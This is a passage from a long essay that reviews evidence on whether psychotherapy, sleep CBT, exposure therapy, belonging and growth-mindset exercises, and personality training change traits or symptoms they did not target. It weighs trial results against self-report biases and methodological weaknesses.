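Trials that target one disorder and have a control group give better estimates of spillover. *The effects of psychotherapy for depression on anxiety symptoms* (Weitz, Kleiboer and colleagues, 2018) combined 52 randomized trials of psychotherapy for depression that also measured anxiety. Compared with control conditions, therapy reduced depression by 0.63 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.52. The effect on anxiety was 0.59 against waitlists, 0.51 against usual care and 0.38 against other controls, such as attention from a therapist or educational material. Up to 14 months after the start of treatment, the effect on anxiety was 0.27.

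Treating anxiety also reduces depression. Cuijpers, Cristea and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of cognitive and behavioural therapies for anxiety disorders on depression*, found that treating panic disorder reduced depression by 0.47 standard deviations, treating generalized anxiety by 0.68 and treating social anxiety by 0.69. Treating depression directly reduced it by 0.81, which in most analyses was not significantly different from the effect of treating anxiety.

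These are large spillovers, but depression and anxiety are hard to tell apart. The PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and the GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire, both include a question about restlessness, so a patient who becomes less restless scores better on both. Some of the therapies also included techniques that therapists use for either problem. Weitz and colleagues acknowledge that part of the benefit may come from features that most therapies share.

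Weitz and colleagues also compared trials with one another. Each extra standard deviation of improvement in depression went with an extra 0.55 in anxiety, and their equation implies that a therapy with no effect on depression would still reduce anxiety by 0.18. If therapy worked only by lowering a common factor, the 0.18 should be zero. This objection is not decisive, because each trial measures its effect on depression with some random error, which flattens the fitted line and raises its intercept.

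### Better sleep and less paranoia

In *The effects of improving sleep on mental health (OASIS)*, Freeman, Sheaves and colleagues (2017) tested whether one symptom causes others. They recruited 3,755 students with insomnia at 26 British universities and randomly assigned about half to an online CBT course for insomnia. The other half continued with their existing care, which was usually little or none. An animated therapist led six sessions of about 20 minutes each, teaching students to spend less time in bed, get up if they could not sleep, relax, and question unrealistic beliefs about sleep.

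After ten weeks, the course had reduced insomnia by 1.11 standard deviations compared with usual care. It had also reduced depression by 0.48, anxiety by 0.33, hallucinations by 0.24 and paranoia by 0.19. The effects on paranoia and hallucinations were about the same size at 22 weeks as at ten.

Symptoms of mania increased by 0.31 standard deviations, and the odds of scoring above the cut-off for a manic episode doubled. This may have been a harmful spillover, but Freeman and colleagues point out that it may also have been a sign that students felt better, because the questionnaire includes questions about cheerfulness, self-confidence and needing less sleep. In their earlier research, students who slept badly reported more manic symptoms, so anyone relying on that correlation would have expected the course to reduce them.

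Freeman and colleagues used a mediation analysis to test whether better sleep caused the fall in paranoia. The course lowered paranoia by 2.27 points overall, but by 0.97 points among students who slept equally well at ten weeks. They attributed the remaining 1.31 points, or 58% of the total, to sleep. They also attributed 39% of the course's effect on hallucinations to sleep. Sleep at three weeks accounted for 30% of the later effect on paranoia, while early changes in paranoia accounted for 4% of the later effect on sleep.

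The evidence that sleep came first is therefore fairly good, but the 58% is less certain than the main result. The researchers randomly assigned students to the course, not to better sleep, so anything else that improved both sleep and paranoia, such as a friendly new flatmate, would inflate the 58%. Students could also have used the relaxation and thinking exercises on their suspicions during the day, so some of the apparent effect of better sleep on paranoia may have come directly from the exercises.

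Dropout was also high. At ten weeks, 61% of the control group answered the questionnaires, but only 39% of the treatment group did. The main results held up in several checks on the missing data, including one that assumed students who left the treatment group had done somewhat worse than the rest. All the measures were questionnaires. The depression questionnaire, the PHQ-9, includes questions about sleep and tiredness, so part of the improvement in depression is the improvement in insomnia counted again. This overlap is much smaller for paranoia, because those questions are about persecution by other people.

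### From spiders to a church tower

Phobias make it easier to separate the treated problem from the untreated one. In exposure therapy, patients approach the thing they fear in small steps. Kodzaga, Dere and Zlomuzica (2023), in *Generalization of beneficial exposure effects to untreated stimuli from another fear category*, recruited 50 people who were afraid of both spiders and heights. They randomly assigned 24 to a single session of up to two hours with a house spider. The session began with looking at the spider in a glass from 150 centimetres away and could end with letting it walk over a bare hand. The treatment steps did not cover how to deal with heights.

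Before the session and a day after it, participants approached a spider and climbed a 72-metre church tower, going as far as they could bear. The researchers scored each test from 0 to 13. The other 26 people took both tests twice, a week apart, with no treatment in between.

On the spider test, the treated group's average rose from 5.3 to 9.2 and the untreated group's from 4.9 to 5.5. On the tower test, the treated group's average rose from 7.5 to 9.8 and the untreated group's from 7.6 to 8.8. Compared with no treatment, exposure improved the spider score by 3.3 points and the tower score by 1.1, about a third as much. The treated group also reported a larger reduction in symptoms on a questionnaire about fear of heights.

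However, when participants stood at the highest point they had reached the first time, the treated group's fear had not fallen significantly more than the untreated group's. Exposure seems to have made people more willing to climb while frightened. The evidence for this is modest, since the difference between the groups' gains on the tower was only just significant (*p* = 0.031) and the study did not follow participants beyond the next day. The untreated group also had no comparable session with the researchers, so some treated participants may have climbed higher because they expected to do better or wanted to please the researchers.

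Spiders and towers look nothing alike, so visual similarity cannot explain the result. Kodzaga and colleagues suggest that participants may have gained confidence from mastering one fear or applied the same coping skills to the other. They also consider a shared cause, which is that people may have an evolved readiness to fear both spiders and heights. A similar effect has been found for cockroaches, which are more like spiders. In *Do oral contraceptives modulate the effects of stress induction on one-session exposure*, people became more willing to approach cockroaches after exposure to spiders. That experiment had no untreated group, but it replicated an earlier one.

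### How quickly the effect fades

Comparing each spillover with the effect on the target gives a rough idea of how far relief spreads.

| What was treated | Untargeted problem | Spillover as a share of the effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (Weitz and colleagues) | Anxiety | 83% |
| Insomnia (Freeman and colleagues) | Depression | 43% |
| Insomnia | Anxiety | 30% |
| Insomnia | Hallucinations | 22% |
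| Insomnia | Paranoia | 17% |
| Fear of spiders (Kodzaga and colleagues) | Avoidance of heights | 35% |

The share generally falls as the untargeted problem becomes less like the target, though nobody has measured how similar the problems are, and someone who has seen the results can easily judge similarity to fit them. The insomnia figures probably exaggerate the decline. Freeman and colleagues admitted only students who slept badly, so insomnia scores varied little at the start, and dividing by a small spread makes an effect look large. Dividing by the spread at ten weeks instead gives effects of about 0.73 on insomnia and 0.20 on paranoia, which raises the share from 17% to 27%. Most of the students also had little paranoia at the start, so it had little room to fall.

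Any of the three mechanisms can explain a decline like this. Paranoia may load less on neuroticism than anxiety does, poor sleep may affect paranoia less, or relaxation exercises may reduce it less. The size of a spillover is therefore weak evidence about its cause.

### A trial that would separate the mechanisms

A trial could distinguish between the three mechanisms by improving the same symptom in different ways. Researchers could recruit people who have both insomnia and depression and randomly assign them to four groups. One group would take a sleeping pill and another a placebo. The other two would take the same CBT course for insomnia, but the therapist would tell one group to use the techniques only at bedtime and the other to use them whenever they seemed helpful. Every week, the researchers would measure sleep, neuroticism, use of the techniques and a range of symptoms, leaving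 questions about sleep out of the depression score.

If poor sleep causes depression, the pill should improve mood more than the placebo, and about as much as CBT when both improve sleep equally. If people reuse skills, mood should improve more in those allowed to use the techniques anywhere than in those who keep them for bedtime, even if both groups sleep equally well. If CBT lowers a common factor, neuroticism should fall first, and then symptoms that have little to do with sleep should improve in proportion to their loadings on that factor. More than one of these explanations could be true. The pill might also affect mood directly, so the researchers would need to test drugs that work in different ways.

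Such a trial would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. If half dropped out, as in OASIS, researchers would have to recruit about 3,100 people for the four groups.

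## The view that a new understanding of oneself spreads, and the test from brief exercises

The people who spent a session with a spider may have climbed further up the church tower because they now saw themselves as able to cope with fear. Some psychologists think a change in how people understand themselves can have much wider effects, on their grades, health and friendships, and that an exercise of an hour or less, which they call a wise intervention, can start such a change.

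### How a small push could grow

Gregory Walton and Timothy Wilson set out the theory in *Wise interventions* (2018). It starts from the working hypotheses people form about themselves, other people and their situation. Walton's examples of the questions behind them include "Do I belong in school?" and "Does my partner love me?" (Stanford University, 2018). People often have to work out the answers without definite information, and a harsh answer can lead to more problems.

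Suppose a first-year student's classmates go to dinner without her. She might conclude that people like her don't belong at this college, or that most people are lonely in their first year. If a short exercise has made the second explanation seem more plausible to her, she is more likely to join a study group or ask a professor for help. When people respond by befriending or helping her, she becomes more confident that she belongs and approaches more people. Walton and Cohen (2011) describe a similar loop for grades, in which students whose grades improve early become more confident that they belong, and this confidence improves their grades further.

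Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on other people's responses. Suppose the exercise makes a student more confident, that 80% of this gain would survive each month by itself, and that other people's responses restore some further share of it:

next month's gain = (0.8 + share restored) × this month's gain

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gain from an exercise shrinks by 20% each month unless other people restore some of it. If they restore nothing, 7% of the gain is left after a year. If they restore 10% of it each month, 28% is left, and if they restore 20%, the gain lasts indefinitely. At 25%, it grows to 1.8 times its original size in a year. This illustrates why supporters of the theory expect the same exercise to work well in one place and fail in another. Walton and Cohen warned that their exercise might not work in openly hostile environments, and that such exercises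 are unlikely to work where students have no opportunities to learn.

### An hour at a selective college

Walton and Cohen tested the theory on 92 first-year students at a selective college, 49 of them Black and 43 white. They expected Black students to benefit more, because people whose group faces negative stereotypes have more reason to wonder whether others will accept them. Students in the treatment group read what they took to be the results of a survey of older students, in which most reported that they had worried about belonging at first but grown more confident with time. The students then wrote an essay about how their own experience matched the survey, and delivered it to a video camera as a speech for future students. Walton and Cohen chose this method because people tend to believe what they have freely argued for. The control group did the same with a survey on other topics,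 such as changes in political attitudes.

In the following week, Black students in the control group felt they belonged less when more had gone wrong that day or the day before. The average correlation between adversity and belonging was −0.45 for them and 0.01 for treated Black students.

Over the next three years, treated Black students earned grade averages 0.24 points higher, on a four-point scale, than untreated Black students with similar earlier grades. The grade gap between Black and white students was 0.29 points in the control group and 0.14 in the treatment group. At the end of college, 28% of treated Black students said they had seen a doctor recently, compared with 60% of untreated Black students. The treated students also reported better health and more happiness. The exercise had no detectable effect on white students.

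The grades came from official transcripts, so a change in how students described themselves cannot explain the gain. It is also hard to attribute the gain to students expecting to benefit, since only 8% could recall the main message three years later and only 14% thought the study had affected them. But the result is based on the grades of just 37 Black students. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.06 to 0.42 points, so the true benefit could be slight or very large.

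The evidence for a loop is weaker than the evidence that grades improved. As the theory predicts, treated Black students' grades rose over time while those of untreated Black students did not. But the difference between the two trends was only just significant (*p* = 0.049). Black students whose sense of belonging depended less on how their day had gone also improved their grades more (*r* = 0.51). But nobody randomly assigned students to have a steady sense of belonging, and a good group of friends might have both steadied it and helped their grades.

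According to Wake Forest University's *Addressing black students' concerns about belonging in college has benefits in adulthood*, Shannon Brady and her colleagues contacted the participants again 7 to 11 years after the exercise. Among Black participants, 68% of the treatment group and 35% of the control group said they had held a leadership position outside work. The treatment group also reported more satisfaction with their lives and careers. The gains in satisfaction appeared mainly among people who said they had found mentors in college, which the exercise had made more likely. The follow-up has the same weakness as the original study because it involved only a few dozen people from one university, as Science News' *A simple exercise on belonging helps black college students years later* points out.

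### Belonging exercises in larger trials

Later trials mostly found smaller effects. *Social Belonging Interventions* (2022), a What Works Clearinghouse review for the US Department of Education, found six trials with college students that met its standards and measured academic achievement.

| Students | Number of students | Effect on grades or exam marks, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Black students at a selective college (Walton and Cohen) | 37 | 0.63 |
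| Students taking introductory calculus | 87 | −0.26 |
| Disadvantaged students, over their first year | 205 | 0.15 |
| Black and Hispanic students | 507 | 0.15 |
| Disadvantaged students at a broad-access university | 521 | 0.23 |
| Students with English as a second language | 2,283 | 0.04 |

The review gives an average effect of 0.16, but it counts every trial equally, and the largest effect came from the smallest trial. Without that trial, the average is 0.06. Weighting all six trials by their number of students gives 0.09. Very small trials can reach statistical significance only when their estimates are large, so the first promising estimate in a field like this is often too large.

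The trial at the broad-access university, which admits most of its applicants, had a more impressive effect on whether students stayed. Among disadvantaged students, 86% of the treatment group stayed continuously enrolled, compared with 76% of the control group. *A customized belonging intervention improves retention of socially disadvantaged students* reports that the benefit lasted two academic years and attributes it to students' greater sense of fitting in a year later.

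The largest test is by Walton, Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *Where and With Whom Does a Brief Social-Belonging Intervention Promote Progress*. It involved 26,911 students at 22 colleges, who did the exercise online in less than half an hour before starting college. According to Stanford University's *Improving student success through social belonging* (2023), the exercise worked best for students from groups that had been less likely to finish the first year at their college. It raised the share of these students who completed the year full-time by two percentage points, but only where their group had opportunities to belong.

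The researchers estimate that if 749 American colleges used the exercise, 12,136 more students would complete their first year full-time each year. Those colleges admit more than a million students a year, so about one in a hundred would benefit in this way. That is a good result for a half-hour exercise, but a much smaller effect than halving the racial gap in grades.

### Beliefs about intelligence

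Growth-mindset exercises are meant to convince students that they can develop their intelligence. Students learn that the brain grows stronger with hard work, as a muscle does, and then explain this to a future student who is struggling. The comparison to a muscle recalls the doctrine of formal discipline that Thorndike attacked. But the exercise could work even if the comparison is a poor one, as long as students who believe it take harder courses and give up less easily.

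Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues (2019), in *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement*, tested two short online sessions on 12,490 ninth-graders in a nationally representative sample of 65 US public high schools. They predicted that pupils in the lower-achieving half of each school would benefit. Among these pupils, the sessions reduced the belief that intelligence is fixed by 0.33 standard deviations and raised grade averages by 0.10 points, or 0.11 standard deviations. The share with an average below 2.0 (a D or an F) fell from 46% to 41%. Among pupils of all abilities, the share taking advanced mathematics the next year rose from 33% to 36%, though the researchers had not preregistered that analysis.

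Yeager and colleagues also predicted that the exercise would work better where classmates approved of taking on challenges. They measured this by whether pupils in the control group chose harder or easier mathematics problems when given the choice. In low- and medium-achieving schools, lower achievers gained 0.08 grade points where pupils were least inclined to choose hard problems and 0.18 where they were most inclined. This fits the theory of a loop, since a pupil who attempts something difficult may be encouraged in one school and mocked in another. But schools where pupils like a challenge may also have better teachers, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether classmates' attitudes caused the difference.

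### Why the same variation divides researchers

In *Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement?*, Macnamara and Burgoyne (2022) combined 63 studies with 97,672 students. The average effect on achievement was 0.05 standard deviations and was no longer significant after they corrected for publication bias. In the six best studies, the effect was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.10. They concluded that the apparent benefits probably come from poor study design, flawed reporting and bias.

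A rival meta-analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of growth mindset interventions* (Burnette, Billingsley and colleagues, 2022), reached a more favourable conclusion. It concentrated on "focal groups", the students whom the original researchers had expected to benefit most. Where schools carried out the exercise as intended, its effect on these students' achievement was 0.14. *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results* notes that the effect was 0.04 for other students.

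The two sides' average effects differ less than their conclusions do. In the national experiment, the exercise raised the grades of the lower-achieving half of students by 0.11 standard deviations. If it did nothing for the rest, the average gain across all students would be about 0.055 standard deviations. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the exercises really help some groups of students more than others.

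In *Why Meta-Analyses of Growth Mindset and Other Interventions Should Follow Best Practices*, Tipton, Bryan and colleagues (2023) argue that asking whether growth-mindset exercises work on average is the wrong question, because the theory predicts that they will help some students more than others. They reanalysed Macnamara and Burgoyne's data and found a significant benefit for at-risk students.

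Macnamara and Burgoyne (2023), in *A Spotlight on Bias in the Growth Mindset Intervention Literature*, reply that researchers often choose which subgroup to emphasize after seeing the results. Suppose an exercise has no effect, and a researcher compares treated and untreated students in five separate subgroups of 400. The differences will vary by chance, and the most favourable of the five will average about 0.12 standard deviations. If enough researchers reported that subgroup as the one they had planned to study, a meta-analysis of focal groups would produce an effect close to 0.14.

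Macnamara and Burgoyne also object that the focal groups were a mixture, including women in a laboratory experiment, students from poor families and students who thought intelligence was fixed. When Macnamara and Burgoyne tested characteristics they had specified in advance, such as family background and the risk of poor grades, none made a significant difference. They also say that Tipton and colleagues altered the data from 22 of the 63 studies, often without explanation.

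The national experiment is the best evidence on this dispute, because Yeager and colleagues chose their subgroup before they saw the results and hired outside companies to collect and process the data. These precautions matter because Macnamara and Burgoyne found that authors in this field with a known financial interest were two and a half times as likely to report positive effects. The experiment is good evidence that lower-achieving pupils can benefit a little. It is less convincing about differences between schools, since the result for classmates' attitudes (*p* = 0.029) was close to the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

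Yeager and Dweck (2020), in *What Can Be Learned from Growth Mindset Controversies*, accept that some tests have failed to find growth-mindset effects. *Relationships between growth mindsets and math achievement across socioeconomic status* describes replication studies in China in which students' mindsets had little or no relationship with the expected academic outcomes. A supporter could blame any of these failures on an unsupportive setting. As with identical elements, the theory is testable only if researchers measure the setting and predict where the exercise will work before they look at the results. Schools deciding whether to adopt an exercise can't be sure it will work for them either, because even for focal groups, Burnette and colleagues expect the effects of future programmes on achievement to range from −0.08 to 0.35.

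### Does the belief do the work?

If grades improve after a growth-mindset exercise, a change in students' beliefs about intelligence may not be the reason. Macnamara and Burgoyne cite an earlier meta-analysis in which the exercises significantly improved achievement in studies where they didn't change students' mindsets, but not in studies where they did. The exercises usually also encourage students to work harder, and the control versions usually don't. That encouragement might improve grades whatever students believe about intelligence.

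The size of the effect in the national experiment raises a similar doubt. The same earlier meta-analysis found that mindset accounted for about 1% of the variation in achievement across 129 studies, a correlation of about 0.1. If that correlation were entirely due to mindset affecting achievement, changing mindsets by 0.33 standard deviations would raise grades by about 0.03 standard deviations, but the actual gain was 0.11. Encouragement may explain the difference, or the correlation may be a poor guide to the effect of changing mindsets, as correlations were for preschool skills.

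The questionnaire might also be at fault. When researchers asked undergraduates what they took "intelligence" to mean on the most common mindset questionnaire, about a third said knowledge, which can grow, and about half said an ability, such as the ability to learn. So an exercise could change a student's answers by changing what she thinks the word means. Students can also often guess which answers the researchers want, because the questions may closely match the wording of the lesson.

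### A changed trait or a changed course of life

Suppose a student who has come to feel that she belongs visits a professor during office hours. The professor becomes her mentor and recommends her for a job, where she learns to run meetings, and years later she chairs a local charity. Each step could lead to the next without making her more extraverted or conscientious. To show that her traits had changed, researchers would need to find that she acted differently in situations that did not depend on these events, such as after moving to a city where nobody knows her.

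The trials of belonging and growth-mindset exercises mostly measured the chain of events that followed the exercise. Their main outcomes were grades, course choices and whether students stayed in college. The longest study also measured doctor visits, leadership positions and satisfaction with life. The importance of mentors in that study also suggests that the exercise worked through a chain of events. If it had made people more outgoing or resilient in general, those who never found a mentor should have benefited too. This evidence is only suggestive, because people who find mentors may differ in other ways from those who don't.

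The closest thing to a changed trait was how Black students in Walton and Cohen's study interpreted setbacks. Three years after the exercise, the treated students were less inclined to agree that when something bad happened, they felt they might not belong at their college, though the difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.052). A lasting tendency to think in a certain way counts as a trait, if a narrow one. But the question was about one college, so nobody knows whether the students also worried less about belonging in a new job.

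The rival meta-analysis, by Burnette and colleagues, offers some evidence of wider changes. It found effects of 0.32 standard deviations on mental health and 0.36 on social functioning, more than twice the effect on achievement, although the estimate for social functioning is very uncertain. A new belief about oneself may affect feelings and friendships more readily than schoolwork, or the difference may come partly from how the outcomes are measured. Researchers can take grades from school records, but they usually measure mental health by asking people how they feel. An exercise that teaches people to think of themselves more hopefully could change their answers without changing much else.

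## The view that much measured spread is changed self-description

Sceptics think much of the measured spread from one trait to others is a change in how people describe themselves. Much of the evidence that training or therapy changes untargeted traits comes from self-report questionnaires. If someone describes herself more favourably in general after an intervention, her answers will make it look as if untargeted traits have changed too.

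### Four ways to change an answer

A man might take an eight-week course on becoming more organized and rate how tidy and reliable he is before and after it.

He probably expects the course to work, and this may lead him to notice the evenings when he clears his desk and forget the ones when he doesn't. The expectation may also lead him to clear his desk more often. In that case he really has changed, though the course's techniques may have had little to do with it.

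He may also want to please the researchers, or feel foolish reporting no progress after eight weeks of effort. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Unlike expectancy, it can change his answers even if he privately thinks he is as messy as ever.

He may also change his standard of comparison, which researchers call response shift. If he used to compare himself with his very tidy sister and now compares himself with the others on the course, his rating will rise. Response shift can also hide a real improvement. Someone who learns what good listening involves may listen better than before but rate herself lower.

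A similar problem arises when researchers ask people afterwards how much they have changed, because the answer depends on how they remember their former selves. Wagner and Gander (2021), in *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Make Us Better People?*, note that people report better relationships and more appreciation of life after bad experiences, but that it is unclear whether they have actually changed.

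Finally, the course may simply leave him feeling better about himself. He may then rate himself as tidier, and also as kinder, calmer and better company. This is the hardest of the four to tell apart from spillover.

### Why a rosier self-view looks like spillover

The earlier model of a common factor shows why. Suppose that nothing connects people's real traits, but that everyone's answers depend partly on how favourably they see themselves, *R*:

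questionnaire score = 0.4 × *R* + everything specific to the trait

Some people see themselves more favourably than others, and this affects how they rate themselves on every desirable trait. If each rating has a loading of 0.4 on this general favourability, any two will correlate 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A course that raises favourability by 0.5 standard deviations will then raise every desirable trait rating by 0.2, including ratings of traits the course never mentioned. A real common factor with loadings of 0.4 would produce the same correlations and gains, so nobody could tell the two apart from the questionnaires alone.

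Psychologists do have a way to check whether a change in one broad trait can explain all the changes in people's answers. It is called measurement-invariance testing, and Olaru and colleagues used it on their coaching data. The method treats each answer as a baseline for that item, plus the person's trait level multiplied by the item's loading, plus error. Researchers then fit three increasingly strict models to the answers from before and after the training:

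1. The loadings and baselines can differ between the two occasions.
2. The loadings must stay the same, so each item has to reflect the trait as strongly as it did before.
3. The baselines must stay the same too, so only people's average level of the trait can change.

Under the third model, each item has to change in proportion to its loading, as in VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test. If the third model fits much worse than the second, a change in the trait cannot fully explain the changes in the items. To decide how much worse is too much, Olaru and colleagues tried several cut-offs on simulated data. They chose one that detected 73% of the simulated violations and wrongly flagged 3% of the datasets that had none.

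An earlier study used the method on cognitive training. Participants' scores changed on four reasoning tests, but a rise in general intelligence could not account for the pattern, so they had probably improved at specific abilities.

When a questionnaire fails the test, people may have changed in some ways and not others, or they may have started to read a question differently. In the coaching study, people working on extraversion agreed more strongly that they had an assertive personality, but their answers to the other questions about assertiveness stayed the same. Olaru and colleagues suggest that these participants may have understood the word "assertive" differently from the questionnaire's designers.

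Passing the test does not rule out a rosier self-view. In the example above, the loadings measure how strongly each answer depends on *R*, so when *R* rises, the answers change in the proportions the third model requires. The test would detect a rosier self-view only if the course raised the answers in different proportions from those in which they normally vary together.

### A placebo for personality training

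Researchers can estimate how much of the improvement in people's scores comes from the content of the training by comparing the training with a placebo, an active control that participants might expect to work. *Can personality be deliberately changed?* reports a preregistered trial of this kind with 3,434 adults. Each participant chose a character strength, a positively valued trait such as kindness or curiosity. The researchers then randomly assigned people to eight weeks of online training in that strength, a placebo or a waitlist.

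They measured the chosen strength both as a state and as a trait. In an earlier pair of trials, Gander, Wagner and Niemiec (2024, *Do character strengths-based interventions change character strengths?*) measured states by how often people had shown a strength during one week.

| Outcome | Training compared with placebo | Training compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen strength, as a state | Larger gain | Larger gain |
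| Chosen strength, as a trait | Similar gain | Larger gain |
| Extraversion and agreeableness | Similar gain | Larger gain |
| Neuroticism | Similar fall | Larger fall |
| Chosen strength as a trait, rated by informants | No difference | No difference |

People who trained one strength reported becoming more extraverted, more agreeable and less neurotic, but people in the placebo group reported much the same benefits, so the specific content of the training didn't cause these wider changes. If the researchers had used only a waitlist, they might well have concluded that training one strength caused them.

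The states are the exception, because the training affected them in a way the placebo did not. This fits the view that people mostly improve at what they practise. A sceptic could reply that someone who has spent eight weeks thinking about kindness will notice and remember more of her own kind acts.

The informants' ratings support the sceptics more directly, because they did not show trained people gaining more than people who had only waited. But the informants rated character strengths, so their ratings don't show whether participants became more extraverted or less neurotic in ways that other people could see.

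### Improving while waiting

A second set of experiments found improvement even in people who had received no training. Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues (2025), in *What explains personality change intervention effects?*, compared two online programmes that lasted three months. One encouraged people to change towards their ideal personality. The other encouraged them to accept themselves as they were, which might have been expected to change their ideals rather than their personality. The second of the three studies added a waitlist.

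Dividing each group's average change by its spread of scores at the start gives the following gains after three months, in standard deviations:

| | Self-improvement | Self-acceptance | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Agreeableness | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Emotional stability | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Openness | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
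| Self-esteem | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

These figures are slightly rough because about 15% of the participants had dropped out by then. But people in all three groups described themselves more favourably on all five traits, and their self-esteem rose more than any of those traits did. A more positive self-view would produce roughly this pattern. The waitlist group gained a little less on some measures, but Krämer and colleagues found no significant differences between its changes and those of the trained groups. People's ideals stayed much the same, even among those who were learning to accept themselves.

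The third study compared control groups set up in different ways. Average neuroticism fell from 3.26 to 3.10 in one group but hardly changed in another (3.03 to 3.04). Krämer and colleagues think that advertising a study as a chance to change one's personality may attract people who are ready to improve and may create expectancy and demand effects. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the difference, since the group that improved started with higher neuroticism.

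Trained people improved more than the waitlist group in the strengths trial but not in the experiments by Krämer and colleagues. The size of the gap between the two groups probably depends on how researchers recruit people and what they tell those who are waiting.

### Other ways to measure change

Informants are useful because they don't share the participant's private hopes or mood, but they see only part of the participant's life. Olaru and colleagues note that a friend may have no reason to notice whether someone is more productive, and that a newly sociable person may behave differently mainly with new acquaintances. In their study, informants answered two questions about each facet while participants answered four, which made small changes harder to detect in informants' ratings. Because old friends may be slow to revise their opinions, they recommend choosing informants who met the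 participant recently and see the relevant behaviour, such as colleagues for conscientiousness.

These weaknesses make a null result hard to interpret. If training raised a trait by 0.2 standard deviations and informants' ratings showed half of that change, researchers would need about 1,570 people with informants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The strengths trial would have had about 1,145 per group if its 3,434 participants had been split equally among three groups and all of them had informants.

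An implicit association test measures how quickly people sort words. Researchers assume that someone who pairs "me" with "calm" faster than "me" with "nervous" sees herself as calm. Reaction times are harder to change to please a researcher than questionnaire answers are. But the test still measures how people see themselves, so a sincere but mistaken new self-image might affect it too.

*Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* describes a trial that used this test with 165 younger and older adults. They signed up for eight weeks of in-person training in handling stress and difficult social situations, and the trial had a waitlist control group. In questionnaires, participants reported becoming more emotionally stable and more extraverted. On the implicit test, extraversion rose but emotional stability did not, although participants had most wanted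 to change their emotional stability. The researchers considered whether implicit self-images are slower to change, but the result for extraversion counts against that. Another study by one of them, Wiebke Bleidorn, did find a change in implicit emotional stability.

Records of behaviour, such as the grades in Walton and Cohen's study or the climbs up the church tower, don't rely on self-description. But behaviour depends on circumstances as well as traits. Someone whose phone records show more calls may have become more sociable or may have started a job in sales. A single act is also a poor guide to a trait, as the research on children's honesty showed, so researchers need to record many acts in different situations.

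### Replies to the sceptics

Informants do sometimes see change. In the original trial of the coaching app, according to the University of Zurich, friends and relatives noticed changes in people who wanted to increase a trait, and both they and the participants still reported these changes three months after the coaching ended. Friends and relatives noticed little change in people who wanted to reduce a trait, most of whom wanted to become less emotionally vulnerable. The researchers suggest that this is because emotional vulnerability is harder to see from the outside. That is plausible, but it means informants are least helpful for neuroticism, the trait for which a better mood is most likely to distort people's own answers. Friends may also know what the participant is working on and look for signs of progress.

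Proyer, Gander and colleagues (2021), in *Can playfulness be stimulated?*, found that an online programme to make adults more playful increased trait playfulness more than a placebo did. The programme also had significant effects on well-being and depression, which it did not target. So the result of the strengths trial may not apply to every kind of training.

Another reply is that a sufficiently structured placebo may itself be a treatment. In *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*, Allemand, Olaru and colleagues (2024) followed 679 users of a coaching programme for three months. The users' weekly ratings provided initial evidence that recognizing one's strengths, gaining insight and practising new behaviour are partly responsible for changes in personality. If a placebo also makes people set aside time, reflect on themselves and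 stick to a plan, it may really make them calmer and more outgoing. According to the trial's own report, non-specific aspects of a structured activity may have produced some of the effects. But Allemand and colleagues' evidence has the same weakness as the trials it is meant to defend, because people rated both their progress and their personality, and seeing themselves more favourably could raise both ratings.

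This reply doesn't work as well for people on a waitlist, who have no such activity to do. But they already want to change, and Olaru and colleagues cite research suggesting that having this goal can itself start to change someone's personality. Some may have started changing before the programme began. Questionnaires cannot show whether they did, because people who had changed and people who merely felt hopeful might give the same answers.

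### A trial that would settle it

Researchers could randomly assign people to training, a placebo or a waitlist. The placebo would need to take as much effort as the training and seem just as likely to work. Researchers could check this by asking people after the first session how much they expected to improve. To avoid attracting people who want to change, they would describe the study as research on daily life rather than a chance to change one's personality, and would choose each person's target trait.

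Before the programme and six months after it, researchers would film each participant in several conversations and tasks with strangers. Raters would watch the films without knowing who had been trained or which film came first. Participants would also answer the usual questionnaire, with some extra questions about desirable qualities that the training could hardly affect, such as a good sense of direction. If the training group rated their sense of direction more highly afterwards, they would probably have become more generous to themselves in general.

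If the sceptics are right, trained people will report improvements in many traits, and perhaps in their sense of direction, but the raters will see no change in the traits that the training didn't target. If the training's effects do spread, the raters will see those traits improve more in the trained group than in the placebo group. If the raters instead see equal improvement in both groups and none on the waitlist, the change is more than self-description, but the trainers are wrong about why their training works.

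## Does psychotherapy change personality traits it was not aimed at?

People who sign up for personality training hope to change their personality, and that hope can bias their answers to questionnaires. Most psychotherapy patients come for something else, such as relief from panic or depression. According to the psychologist Brent Roberts, few therapists try to change personality traits, even when they treat personality disorders. But many researchers have given patients personality questionnaires as well as measures of symptoms, so there is plenty of evidence on whether traits change anyway.

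### What 207 studies found

*A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts, Luo and colleagues, 2017) combined 207 studies that measured people's traits during treatment or other programmes. The studies had more than 20,000 participants, according to Yates (2017) in *Counseling, antidepressants change personality for the better, researchers find*. The treatments included therapy, antidepressants and stays in hospital.

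Over an average of 24 weeks, trait scores improved by 0.37 standard deviations. This figure combines trials with control groups and studies that only compared patients before and after treatment, though Roberts and colleagues found improvements in both kinds of study.

Emotional stability changed most, followed by extraversion. Agreeableness and conscientiousness changed by small but statistically significant amounts, and openness did not change significantly. After about three months of treatment, patients' emotional stability had risen by about half as much as it usually does over adult life. Patients with anxiety disorders changed the most and those with substance-use problems the least.

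Most of the change came in the first month of therapy, and it levelled off after three months. Roberts calls this the most surprising result, because no existing theory of personality traits predicted such fast change. The kind of therapy made little difference, but the average study had only 91 participants. If researchers split 91 people evenly between two therapies whose effects differ by 0.2 standard deviations, they have about a 16% chance of detecting the difference. Pooling many studies helps, but comparing therapies across studies also means comparing different patients and clinics.

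### Which traits count as untargeted?

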